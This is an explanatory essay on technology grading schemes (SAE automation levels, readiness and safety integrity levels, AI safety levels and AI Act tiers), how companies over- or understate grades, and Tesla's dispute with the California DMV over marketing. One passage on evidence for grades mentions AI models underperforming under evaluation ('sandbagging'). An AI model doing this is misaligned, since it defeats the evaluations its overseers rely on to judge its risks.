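# How levels of automation, readiness and safety are misread by markets and regulators

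## What a grade measures and who assigns it

A grading scheme for technology is a fixed set of levels, usually numbered, into which engineers or officials sort machines, components or uses. The engineering association SAE International defines levels 0 to 5 for driving features in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard first issued in 2014. Space agencies and defence ministries rate the maturity of new technologies with technology readiness levels (TRLs), from 1 to 9. Designers of chemical plants and railways use safety integrity levels (SILs), from 1 to 4, to specify how dependably a protective function must reduce risk. Schemes for AI have appeared since 2023. The AI company Anthropic has AI Safety Levels (ASLs), its competitor OpenAI rates certain abilities of its models "High" or "Critical", and the European Union's AI Act sorts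 AI systems into tiers with different legal duties.

Levels are appealing because they are short. An engineer, an investor and a member of parliament can all repeat "Level 4", though perhaps only the engineer has read the definition. Each scheme has a narrow purpose that many people who repeat its levels don't know.

### Four kinds of grade

Suppose a farmer buys a new insecticide. Its capability is which insects it kills, as listed on the label. Its maturity is how far it has been tested, whether only in a greenhouse or on working farms for ten seasons. Its hazard is how poisonous it is to people. Assurance is the strength of the steel cabinet where the farmer locks it.

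None of these facts can be inferred from the others. A deadly product may be kept in a flimsy cabinet, and moving it to a stronger one does not make it less deadly. A visitor who sees a heavy steel door and concludes that the contents are mild has mistaken an assurance grade for a hazard grade.

The same distinctions apply to technology. A *capability grade*, such as an SAE level, describes what a system does or what its makers designed it to do. A *maturity grade*, such as a TRL, describes how far someone has demonstrated a technology, and in what conditions. A *hazard grade* describes how much harm a system or use could cause, which is roughly the idea behind the AI Act's tiers. An *assurance grade* describes how strong the safeguards, or the evidence for safety, are or must be. A SIL is easy to misread because it can refer either to the level a plant needs or to the level its equipment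 achieves.

*A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024) keeps the SAE level for cars as a "level of responsibility", meaning what the person in the driver's seat has to do. It adds a separate readiness scale modelled on TRLs and a code for the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a feature is meant to work. Betz and colleagues argued that two Level 4 vehicles may have little in common. One may be able to drive itself at night while the other cannot, or one may be a research car whose safety concept would never scale beyond a single vehicle. Their notation describes a driving system with a string of codes for level, country, other traffic, road type, weather and light, and speed, followed by a readiness level. The string is far more informative than "Level 4", but it would be hard to use in an advertisement,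 which partly explains why the single number is still used.

AI companies have also had to separate different things covered by a single label. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "ASL" (AI Safety Level) referred both to models and to the safeguards around them until October 2024, when the company restricted it to safeguards.

### Order without distance

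Most of these scales are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank things without measuring how far apart they are. In the United Nations' system for labelling chemicals, for example, category 1 is the most dangerous. For poisons that people swallow, category 2 covers lethal doses between 5 and 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, category 3 covers 50 to 300, and category 4 covers 300 to 2,000. Because the steps are unequal, the category numbers don't show how many times more dangerous one product is than another. Fire ratings for storage cabinets, by contrast, count minutes, so a 60-minute rating represents twice as long as a 30-minute rating.

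Averaging is where this does damage. Bakke and Haskins (2018), in *Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox*, reworked an earlier comparison of two sets of six technologies. Every technology in one set stands at TRL 6. The other set has levels 4, 5, 5, 7, 7 and 8, and since (4 + 5 + 5 + 7 + 7 + 8) / 6 = 6, the averages tie. Bakke and Haskins then replaced each level with a weight from the researcher Edmund Conrow, who had spaced the levels according to the resources that each step consumes:

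| TRL | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conrow's weight | 1.14 | 1.97 | 2.74 | 4.26 | 6.81 |

With these weights, the step from 7 to 8 is more than three times as large as the step from 5 to 6. The uniform set now averages 2.7 and the mixed set 3.4, so the two tied before only because of how the levels were numbered. The mixed set now looks more mature, although the original study found that it carried the greater risk of delay. Bakke and Haskins suggest that either every technology needs to be close to TRL 7 or the scale is unfit for this sort of arithmetic. Both could be true. Even with better weights, an average hides the one immature part that delays the rest.

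People still subtract levels, sometimes with useful results. Bakke and Haskins report a 2012 study by Dacus, who measured how far technologies fell short of TRL 8 when projects integrated them. Projects that kept the largest shortfall within a recommended limit of three ran 7.7 months late on average and 3.2% over cost. Those that exceeded the limit ran 31.2 months late and 35.5% over. The rule doesn't need subtraction, because it is equivalent to requiring every technology to be at TRL 5 or above, which depends only on the order of the levels. Dacus also proposed squaring the shortfalls and adding them up. That formula does assume that the levels are evenly spaced, and the delay and cost figures are not evidence for it.

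SILs come closest to a measured scale, since each step represents a roughly tenfold cut in the permitted chance of dangerous failure. Driving levels are the furthest from one. SAE International calls them "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers name different divisions of labour between person and machine. On this view, Level 4 is not better or more sophisticated than Level 2, and a "Level 2.5" is meaningless. The standard gives the example of airport shuttles, which have operated at Level 4 on enclosed tracks for decades, although a Level 3 feature that copes with open roads and bad weather is much harder to build.

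The argument is sound about quality, but the levels do have an order in one respect. Each step up gives the machine more of the driving task or removes a limit on where it may drive, and the same standard describes a "step-wise progression" through the levels. Anyone who numbers levels from 0 to 5 and names the top one "full" should expect people to rank them.

### Four questions to ask of a grade

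A reader who meets a grade needs to know what it applies to, who assigned it, on what evidence, and what follows from it.

A grade may apply to a component, a function, a whole system or a use. TRLs apply to single technologies, and one limitation Bakke and Haskins list is that TRLs don't measure whether the parts work together. SAE levels apply to a feature while it is switched on. One car may offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, so the car as a whole has no single level. The AI Act grades mainly by use, so software that ranks job applicants is subject to requirements that don't apply to software that recommends films.

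The party that assigns a grade is very often the one with the most to gain or lose from it. Carmakers grade their own features. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic invites outside reviewers to comment publicly on its risk reports but makes the decisions itself. There is a case for self-grading, since the maker usually knows the product best, but it makes the evidence behind a grade more important.

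That evidence varies widely. An SAE level rests on design intent, or what the maker says the system is meant to do, rather than on how it performs. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify a level, and a Level 5 feature that encounters a road it cannot handle does not automatically drop to Level 4. TRLs rest on demonstrations, but competent people interpret the same demonstration differently. In a 2009 survey that Bakke and Haskins describe, technology developers and managers rated identical data three levels apart. They disagreed partly over the phrase "relevant environment". Developers thought tests in real conditions cost too much, while managers thought simulations were an inadequate substitute. AI models pose a problem that valves and sensors do not, because a model may perform worse under evaluation than in real use. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging", and its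 framework allows for assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

A grade may have no consequences. SAE's standard imposes no requirements, and SAE International warns against calling a feature unsafe because it doesn't meet the definition of some level. OpenAI does attach requirements to its grades. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Consequences can also come before the grade. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 7 August that its model Astra might be "Critical" for cybersecurity. It then extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept many research workloads paused until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI made the designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

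| Scheme and kind of grade | What it applies to | Who assigns it | On what evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE levels 0–5 (capability) | A driving feature while engaged | The manufacturer | Design intent | Nothing under the standard; duties under some laws |
| TRLs 1–9 (maturity) | A single technology | Developers or assessors | Tests and demonstrations | Often funding, or approval to integrate |
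| SILs 1–4 (assurance) | A safety function | Plant designers set the need; suppliers and certifiers attest what equipment can support | Risk analysis, failure data, audits of development | Requirements for design, testing and upkeep |
| ASLs (assurance) | Safeguards around a model | Anthropic | Model evaluations and risk assessment | Protections that the company maintains |
| OpenAI's High and Critical (capability, as a sign of hazard) | A model's ability in one area of risk | OpenAI | Capability evaluations and expert judgement | Safeguards before release, or already in development |
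| EU AI Act tiers (mainly hazard) | Mostly a system's intended use | Lawmakers set the tiers; providers classify first; authorities can object | Intended purpose, compared with lists in the law | A ban, heavy duties, disclosure or few duties |

### Overstatement, understatement and lock-in

When money or duties depend on a grade, people have reasons to prefer one level over another. *Overstatement* is claiming a higher grade than the facts support, and *understatement* is claiming a lower one. People usually overstate a grade to get money, such as a sale to a buyer who wants the more advanced product or the next grant from a funding agency. They typically understate it to avoid permits, tests or liability. If permits are required from Level 3 up, a carmaker can avoid applying for one by describing its feature as Level 2. A company can overstate a product's grade to customers and understate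 it to the regulator, as long as the two rely on different statements.

Developers may have reasons to push hazard and capability ratings for AI models in either direction. A high rating can bring costly safeguards, but it may also serve as publicity because it implies that the model is capable. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how expensive the safeguards are, and the direction of any bias is hard to guess in advance.

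*Regulatory lock-in* occurs when a law, contract or funding rule keeps using a grade after the grade's technical basis has changed or proved unsuitable. It usually begins as a convenience, because lawmakers need a boundary and engineers have already drawn one. SAE International lists questions of legal scope among the purposes of its levels. Firms then organise their compliance around the boundary, officials learn to administer it, and few people want to reconsider it.

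The definitions also change between editions. Earlier editions of SAE's standard limited vehicles built solely for automated operation to Levels 4 and 5, but the 2021 edition also allows Level 3 if a remote person is ready to take over. A statute that copied the old wording would not have changed with the standard. Another revision is coming, since the standard's international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is still in print but listed as "to be revised".

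AI frameworks change even faster. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. How much lock-in a law causes depends on how it is drafted. It can keep up with revisions if it requires developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, but not if it copies a particular threshold. An old grade in a statute is not always a case of lock-in, because firms also need rules that stay the same long enough to plan around.

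A wrong belief about a grade can originate with the audience or with the grader. In an *honest misreading*, the grader applies the scheme correctly, but the audience infers something the scheme does not cover, as when a buyer takes Level 4 to mean "safer than Level 2". In a *misstatement*, the grader reports a level, or a fact behind it, that is wrong under the scheme's own definition. Misstatements can be unintentional, so a three-level gap between two assessors, as in the 2009 survey, does not prove that either was dishonest. The difficult cases fall between the two, where a company states the correct grade in the manual but gives the product a name that suggests a higher one.

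Design intent makes such cases harder to settle. If a level depends on what the manufacturer meant to build, most of the evidence is in the manufacturer's files, and poor performance on the road does not disprove the claim. An outsider can still compare what the company told different audiences about the same feature.

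## The six levels of driving automation and how people read them

### Where the levels came from

The practice of grading automation is older than the automated car. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied remote-controlled undersea vehicles and described ten ways an operator and a computer might share the work. Their scale ran from the person doing everything to the computer acting without consulting anyone. Sheridan wrote in a 2018 comment, cited in *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020), that such levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation" and that the US categories for cars did not suit their context.

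In a 2013 report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) sorted driving systems into five levels. SAE International largely adopted these levels for its standard, J3016. It added a sixth level at the top, for a system with no limits on where it can drive, and changed the names to make room, so BASt's "full" automation became SAE's "high" automation.

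Barbara Wendling, who chaired the task force behind J3016, explained why it was needed in Gardner Business Media's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means*. When SAE set up its committee on automated driving in 2011, engineers, legislators and regulators had no common definitions. "Driverless" could mean a car with nobody in it, or a car whose driver was not controlling it at that moment.

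The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, issued its own scheme in 2013, with levels only from 0 to 4. Its Level 4 was a vehicle that could drive a whole trip by itself. After the first edition of J3016 came out in January 2014, "Level 4" had two meanings in the United States until federal officials switched to SAE's six levels in their 2016 Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart* also describes this switch.

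SAE International revised J3016 in September 2016, June 2018 and April 2021. The first edition used the vague term "driving mode", which later editions replaced with "operational design domain" (ODD). For the 2021 edition, SAE worked with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and added terms and definitions for how people can help a driverless car remotely. The two organizations began work on the next edition in August 2023.

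### How a feature gets its level

J3016 starts from the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, including steering, accelerating, braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing a destination or route. A feature counts as driving automation only if it performs part of this task continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged, so a car with only this feature is at Level 0, even if it prevents many crashes.

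A feature moves up one level with each "yes" to the following questions, taken in order:

| Question about the feature | Level if the answer is yes | The person's role while it is on |
|---|---|---|
| Does it continuously control either steering or speed? | 1, driver assistance | Drives, with some help |
| Does it control both at once? | 2, partial automation | Still drives, watches the road and may have to take over at any moment |
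| Does it also do all the watching and responding? | 3, conditional automation | May look away but must take over when asked |
| Does it also reach safety by itself when something goes wrong? | 4, high automation | Passenger |
| Does it work wherever a typically skilled driver could drive? | 5, full automation | Passenger |

The third question matters most to the person in the driver's seat. A Level 2 feature detects many things, such as the car in front, but it cannot recognise some events, and the driver has to notice those without any warning. Wendling's example, in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), is an object falling off the truck ahead.

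The fourth question is about *fallback*, the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it was built for. A Level 3 feature asks the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 4 feature must always be able to bring the car to a stable stop without help. Wendling described a car that can pull over onto the shoulder by itself but has nowhere to go when it fails on a bridge without one, which puts it at Level 3.

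The rule can produce odd results when the person is not in the car. Suppose a driverless car must cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked vehicle. If someone in a control room steers it around with a joystick, Wendling said, the car is at Level 3. If the same person instead sends an instruction that the car carries out, it is at Level 4, even though a pedestrian would see no difference.

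The fifth question is about the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a feature is designed to work. SAE International treats the division of work and the conditions of use as independent axes, and acknowledges that it combined them into one set of levels for simplicity. Describing a feature at Levels 1 to 4 accurately therefore requires both the level and the ODD. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on the website Newly Possible, presents the two together as the developer's promise to the public. People usually omit the ODD when they repeat a level, which leaves out much of that promise.

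An observer can't tell a car's level by watching it, because the level depends on what the manufacturer intended. Under Section 8 of J3016, someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still the "fallback-ready user", since the design assigns them that role. Similarly, a test car whose makers are developing a Level 4 feature is at Level 4 even if a safety driver supervises it throughout. The roles depend on the design "in combination with the instructions provided to the user", so the wording of a manual can help to determine a level.

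### A slow shuttle and a fast car

A hypothetical shuttle carries visitors around a fenced hospital campus. It drives one two-kilometre loop at 15 kilometres per hour, in daylight, and stops whenever anything blocks its path. Nobody on board is expected to do anything. If a sensor fails, the shuttle halts and calls for help. It passes the first four questions and fails the fifth, so it is Level 4.

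A hypothetical car has a feature that works on most roads, at motorway speed, at night and in rain. It recognises cyclists and traffic lights and needs the driver's help only once in 5,000 kilometres. The car's maker tells drivers to keep watching the road because the feature cannot detect when it needs help. The feature therefore fails the third question and is at Level 2.

The car's software solves a much harder problem than the shuttle's. It could probably be adapted to the shuttle's loop quickly, but the shuttle's software could not handle a motorway. The shuttle has an easy route, like the airport shuttles that SAE International uses as an example.

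The levels don't rank safety either. A higher level means that the machine does more of the driving, which is an improvement only if it drives well. At 15 kilometres per hour, even mediocre software can do only limited harm. The car's safety depends on how often its driver catches the one event in 5,000 kilometres, which the level doesn't measure. If the maker kept the same software but told drivers they could look away, it would be claiming Level 3, and the car would become more dangerous.

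### What drivers understand

In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues tested whether drivers could work out their own role from the levels. They surveyed 292 people online in July 2018. Of these, 111 read SAE's names and definitions, and 181 read plainer definitions that the researchers had written, with one of three sets of names. For each of six types of automation, people ticked the tasks they would still perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. They earned a point for each box they correctly ticked or left empty, up to four per type.

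The average score was 2.77. That is worse than it sounds, because someone who ticked boxes at random would average 2. The comparison between the two vocabularies came out even:

| SAE name | Best-scoring plainer name | Score for the plainer version | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No driving automation (0) | Intervention technology | 3.05 | SAE |
| Driver assistance (1) | Assisted driving | 3.52 | Plainer version |
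| Partial automation (2) | Supervised driving | 2.65 | No clear difference |
| Conditional automation (3) | Self-driving test vehicle | 2.53 | Plainer version |
| High automation (4) | Conditional self-driving | 1.62 | SAE |
| Full automation (5) | Driverless | 3.06 | No clear difference |

Even this result slightly overstates how well the plainer vocabulary did, because Seppelt and colleagues chose the best of their three names for each comparison. One of its two wins is also doubtful, because the two groups were answering questions about different things: the "self-driving test vehicle" needs a professional to supervise it, whereas SAE's Level 3 is for ordinary drivers, who may look away.

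The score of 1.62 is below what guessing would achieve. The definition described a car that does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on highways, but many people apparently concluded that they would still have work to do. They may have mistaken a limit on where the car drives itself for a limit on how far they could rely on it there. J3016 combines the two in a single number. However, the sample was not typical of drivers. Its average age was over 60, and the researchers recruited through notices online and on university websites.

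People did best at the extremes, where either the driver or the machine does nearly everything. Seppelt and colleagues therefore suggested telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". The idea is sensible, but the survey tested only two six-part vocabularies, not this two-part one. Level 3 would be hard to label, because the person is riding until the car prompts them to take over.

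Buyers are more likely to see a product name than a definition, and names seem to affect how responsible drivers feel. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of this effect. Harms and others (2021) found that drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained "auto" or "automatic" than when it contained "assist". Abraham and others (2017) found that names alone changed how people divided responsibility between themselves and the car. Suggestive names were common. Schram (2019) reported that four out of ten commercial vehicles had "pilot" in the name of a Level 2 function.

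Studies of names show what people believe, which may differ from how they drive. Canellas and Haga cite a 2018 survey of 1,212 owners of cars with driver assistance, in which many said they were willing to look away from the road or do other things while the technology was on. The survey researchers thought this might reflect a poor understanding of what the systems were for. It could also reflect experience, because a driver who has looked away many times without harm may understand the instructions and still ignore them.

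Harms and others also found that 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car was then on sale in Europe. The figure is hard to interpret because it depends on what people mean by "self-driving". Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, raised the same problem with another survey in Streetsblog's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*. In that survey, the market research firm J.D. Power and two partners asked drivers to choose the best of seven definitions of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle". The researchers counted answers that matched Level 4 or Level 5 as correct and found that people who thought they knew more did worse.

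Koopman pointed out that J3016 rejects the term "self-driving", grades features and not vehicles, and reserves "full" for Level 5, so one of the answers marked "correct" was wrong. He went too far in calling the results essentially meaningless, because only the marking was at fault and the answers still show what people take the phrase to mean. But he has a strong argument that car buyers have little chance of applying the standard correctly if specialists in surveys, vehicle technology and driver education could not.

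Kim and colleagues found another reason for the confusion. Carmakers mention the levels in press releases and on websites, but not in the owner's manuals the researchers examined for Level 2 systems, including Ford's BlueCruise, Cadillac's Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPilot Assist. Under J3016, manufacturers are expected to explain a feature's limits in the manual. A customer can therefore learn a system's level from an advertisement and find no explanation of it in the manual.

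### The quarrel over the standard

Canellas and Haga, who had studied how people work with automation in aviation and the military, believe that the levels lead to bad design as well as confusion. They focus on Level 2, where, in their account, engineers automate whatever they can and leave the driver mostly watching. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot watch a machine attentively for long. A driver with little to do loses track of the traffic, and then has to judge when the system can't handle the situation and take over immediately. Listing who does what hides this difficulty, because it assumes that the leftover tasks make a job that a person can do.

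The psychology is well established, but it is less clear that J3016 is to blame for how the cars were designed. Manufacturers could have combined automatic steering with cruise control whether or not anyone called the result Level 2, and Sheridan criticized people who treat a description as a design guide. The criticism applies better to regulators. NHTSA adopted the levels as its own categories, and Canellas and Haga note that many US states allowed Level 2 on the road without formal regulation. Levels that describe the driver's role had then come to separate regulated products from unregulated ones.

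Companies can also understate a system's level. A company testing a system meant to be driverless on public roads can say that it is only Level 2, because a human is supervising, to try to escape oversight. Koopman calls this the "level two loophole". J3016 does not permit it, since a test car has the level that its makers intend for the finished product. But the company itself declares that intention, so an outsider can rarely prove an understatement.

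Wendling defended the standard in her 2021 interview with SAE International. She called J3016 a convention that could have been different but is at least comprehensive and coherent. She added that its critics could not have the argument without its vocabulary. She has a point, as the levels seem to work well in a modest role. In a workshop that Kim and colleagues held with seven experts from research, industry and government, the levels emerged as a useful common language at the start of a project or a piece of regulation, before engineers and officials moved on to specific features and requirements.

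She also insisted that there is "no such thing as Level 2-Plus", although suppliers such as ZF and Mobileye have advertised their products as "L2+". In her view, marketing people will play games with names, but a company that promises Level 3 and delivers Level 2 faces serious liability and exposure by its competitors. These threats discourage overstatement but do little about Koopman's loophole, because a competitor that also tests cars on public roads may want to use it too.

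Her claim that J3016 is "not really aimed at the general public" is less convincing. The 2021 text lists the media and public discourse among the standard's intended uses, and SAE International's *SAE Updates J3016 Automated Driving Graphic* (2019) presented a new chart to explain the levels to consumers. The announcement described Level 5 as "full vehicle autonomy", although the current standard advises against the word "autonomous" and against describing the vehicle itself as automated. Wendling conceded that the committee and its professional designers had found no correct way to draw the work of watching and responding. Levels 2 and 3 differ in who does that work, so the chart is least clear about the distinction that is most dangerous to misunderstand.

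### Proposed replacements

Several organisations have tried to do better. Warg, Thorsén and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles*, compare schemes from Koopman and from the technology companies Mobileye and Zenseact. Kim and colleagues add those of BASt and Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates cars for safety. All of them use fewer categories than SAE, and none relies on numbers. They differ mainly over Level 3, where a person may stop watching but remains the backup:

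| Proposal | Categories | Where Level 3 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP and BASt | Assisted, automated, autonomous | "Automated" |
| Koopman | Driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation, vehicle testing | No obvious place |
| Mobileye | Eyes-on/hands-on, eyes-on/hands-off, eyes-off/hands-off, no driver | "Eyes-off/hands-off", if the car can stop safely when the driver does not respond |
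| Zenseact | Supervised, unsupervised | No separate category |
| Seppelt and colleagues | Driving, riding | No separate category |

Under J3016, a Level 3 feature may depend on the person to reach safety, at least some of the time. Mobileye's version requires the car to reach safety on its own if the driver does not take over at the edge of the ODD, so a distracted person is no longer the last safeguard. It keeps the human for situations where safety is not at stake, such as when a police officer's hand signal leaves the car stationary.

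Koopman's scheme is also partly a safety rule. He would restrict supervised automation to keeping a lane and controlling speed on highways, because he considers it too dangerous to rely on ordinary drivers as a backup when a car turns at an intersection. His separate category for testing would make the "level two loophole" harder to use, since a trained safety driver would no longer make an experimental vehicle look like a consumer product. Unlike SAE International's levels, which can describe a feature without judging whether anyone should sell it, Koopman's categories sometimes include that judgment.

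BASt, whose legal study supplied most of SAE's levels, published its three-part scheme for the public in 2021, after Euro NCAP had introduced similar categories. The scheme doesn't replace the detailed levels that engineers use. Kim and colleagues, one of whom works at BASt, favour a similar division. Their expert layer would describe capability, ODD and human responsibility separately, while their public layer would have perhaps four modes: manual, assisted, supervised and unsupervised.

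They admit that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise, and their workshop did not test whether drivers understand the four modes. In a survey by Seppelt and colleagues, plainer language made some types of automation easier to understand and others harder, which is a reason for caution. Warg and colleagues noted in 2023 that no alternative was as widely accepted as SAE's levels. Statutes that refer to the levels also make a change harder, and a carmaker that adopted clearer terms on its own would have to explain to customers why its rivals' cars had a number and its own did not.

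## Tesla's driver assistance as described to buyers and to regulators

Tesla sells driver assistance under names that suggest more automation than Level 2. In 2014 it introduced the name Autopilot for features that keep a car in its lane and control its speed. Since 2016 it has also sold a more expensive package called "Full Self-Driving Capability" (FSD), which later gained a feature for driving on city streets. In customers' cars, the driver must supervise all of these features. Tesla has been clear about this with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers and issues permits for automated vehicles. PlainSite, a legal transparency group, obtained some of their correspondence through public-records requests, so outsiders can compare it with what Tesla told customers and investors at about the same time.

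### Two accounts of the same software

From October 2016, Tesla claimed on its website that its new cars had the hardware they needed for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) describes a later lawsuit over this claim. From May 2021, Tesla also advertised a system designed for short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

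In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that the cars would be capable of driverless operation by the end of 2020. In December 2020, Ars Technica reported, he said he was "extremely confident" that they would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021. On an earnings call in January 2021, quoted by Insurance Journal (2021), he said he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year.

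Tesla claimed much less in its letters to the DMV. In November 2020 the agency asked about a pilot of the new city feature, Autosteer on City Streets, popularly known as the FSD beta. Tesla replied with a list, reproduced by Pixel Envy, of things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads. In December, the month of Musk's "extremely confident" interview, Tesla's associate general counsel Eric Williams wrote that the company expected no improvements that would hand the whole driving task to the system. The final release would "continue to be an SAE Level 2" feature, as quoted by The Deep Dive. He added that neither Autopilot nor FSD Capability was an autonomous system, as Carscoops reported.

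On a call on 9 March 2021, DMV officials asked a Tesla engineer, CJ Moore, about Musk's prediction of Level 5 by the end of the year. One official wrote that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality per CJ", in detailed notes that the California DMV (2021) later released. Tesla described itself as "firmly in L2" and thought that higher levels would require roughly one or two million miles per driver intervention. By then, the pilot's 824 cars had driven about 153,000 miles in total. Even without a single intervention, that distance would have been far too short to show that the software was ready.

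The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other. SAE International grades features, and Williams was writing about City Streets, so Tesla could call that feature Level 2 and still promise a more capable one later. Customers who had paid for FSD could hardly have known that Tesla did not expect the "FSD beta" to become the driverless system they were waiting for. The website's wording is harder to excuse, because J3016 assigns levels by design intent, and a system *designed* to make whole trips with no action from the person in the driver's seat is at least Level 4, however badly it drives today.

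### What each description is worth

Appearing to have a higher level of automation helps sell cars. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that customers paid thousands of dollars for autonomous driving capability. Musk told investors on a 2026 earnings call that many people were really buying full self-driving "with a car attached" (transcribed in Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

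A feature classified as Level 2 faces fewer regulatory requirements. California requires a permit to test or deploy a car with a feature at Level 3 or above, and in April 2021 the DMV reminded Tesla that it had promised to apply for one if it built such a feature. Companies with testing permits must use trained test drivers, report collisions and file yearly counts of disengagements, when the human takes over from the system. City Streets was exempt as a Level 2 product, so Tesla could give it to 71 people who did not work for the company, and it planned to add hundreds more.

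The federal regulator NHTSA collects reports of serious crashes even when the system involved is only Level 2. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) draws on these reports, but heavy redaction limits what the public can learn from them.

The DMV made its own checks of the level Tesla claimed. In a January 2022 letter, its director, Steve Gordon, explained that staff had watched several demonstrations and consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley. In one demonstration the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own", according to TechYes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*. This is good evidence about performance, which J3016 doesn't grade. The DMV was applying California's legal definition, which refers to what the technology is capable of. Awkwardly, this definition makes an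 experimental system easier to keep outside the permit rules the worse it drives.

Uber had made a similar argument to the same agency. In December 2016 it began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a testing permit. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the project, argued that the cars were not "autonomous" under California law because an employee had to monitor them at all times. He compared them to Teslas with Autopilot. The DMV disagreed, and within about a week it revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved the cars to Arizona and obtained a California permit the following year.

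Levandowski was right that the cars needed a person, but Uber was openly developing driverless taxis, and its engineers would sit behind the wheel only until the software was good enough. Williams had told the DMV in writing that Tesla's finished City Streets feature would still need a driver. Musk's forecasts suggested otherwise, but they were not part of an application to the agency. Uber's argument fits the "level two loophole" that Koopman described, but Uber's plans were too public for it to work. The argument also relied on human supervision, which failed in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking away from the road.

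### The California marketing case

The DMV accepted the level of automation Tesla assigned to its system, then challenged the language Tesla used to market it. The agency dates its accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences to November 2023. They concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and the website's promise of trips without any action by the driver.

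Tesla responded that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had given them "implicit approval" by doing nothing, and that a ban would violate its right to free speech, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers pointed to the many notices telling drivers to supervise the car. They also argued that "capability" described what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). WardsAuto reported a related argument that "self-driving" was "aspirational".

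Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge, refused to dismiss the case and heard the evidence on 21–25 July 2025. In a proposed decision of 20 November, she concluded that both names were misleading and broke state law. She wrote that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). She proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.

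The DMV adopted her findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer's licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer's suspension took effect. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), published on 17 February, announced that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so its sales continued without interruption.

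Tesla had nevertheless sued four days earlier to overturn the ruling, as Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reported. The suit appears to be still pending. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports Tesla's complaint that the DMV called no consumer witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor. The complaint is fair as a point about what the ruling proves, because a judge can decide that wording is likely to mislead without hearing from anyone it misled. The ruling is therefore better evidence of how Tesla worded its claims than of what its customers believed.

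In April 2026 Musk acknowledged that cars with "Hardware 3", which Tesla installed from early 2019 to early 2023, cannot drive themselves without supervision. Bloomberg put the number of these cars in the millions. If "capability" was a promise about later software, Tesla cannot keep that promise for these cars without replacing equipment that it had advertised as sufficient.

### Crashes, recalls and verdicts

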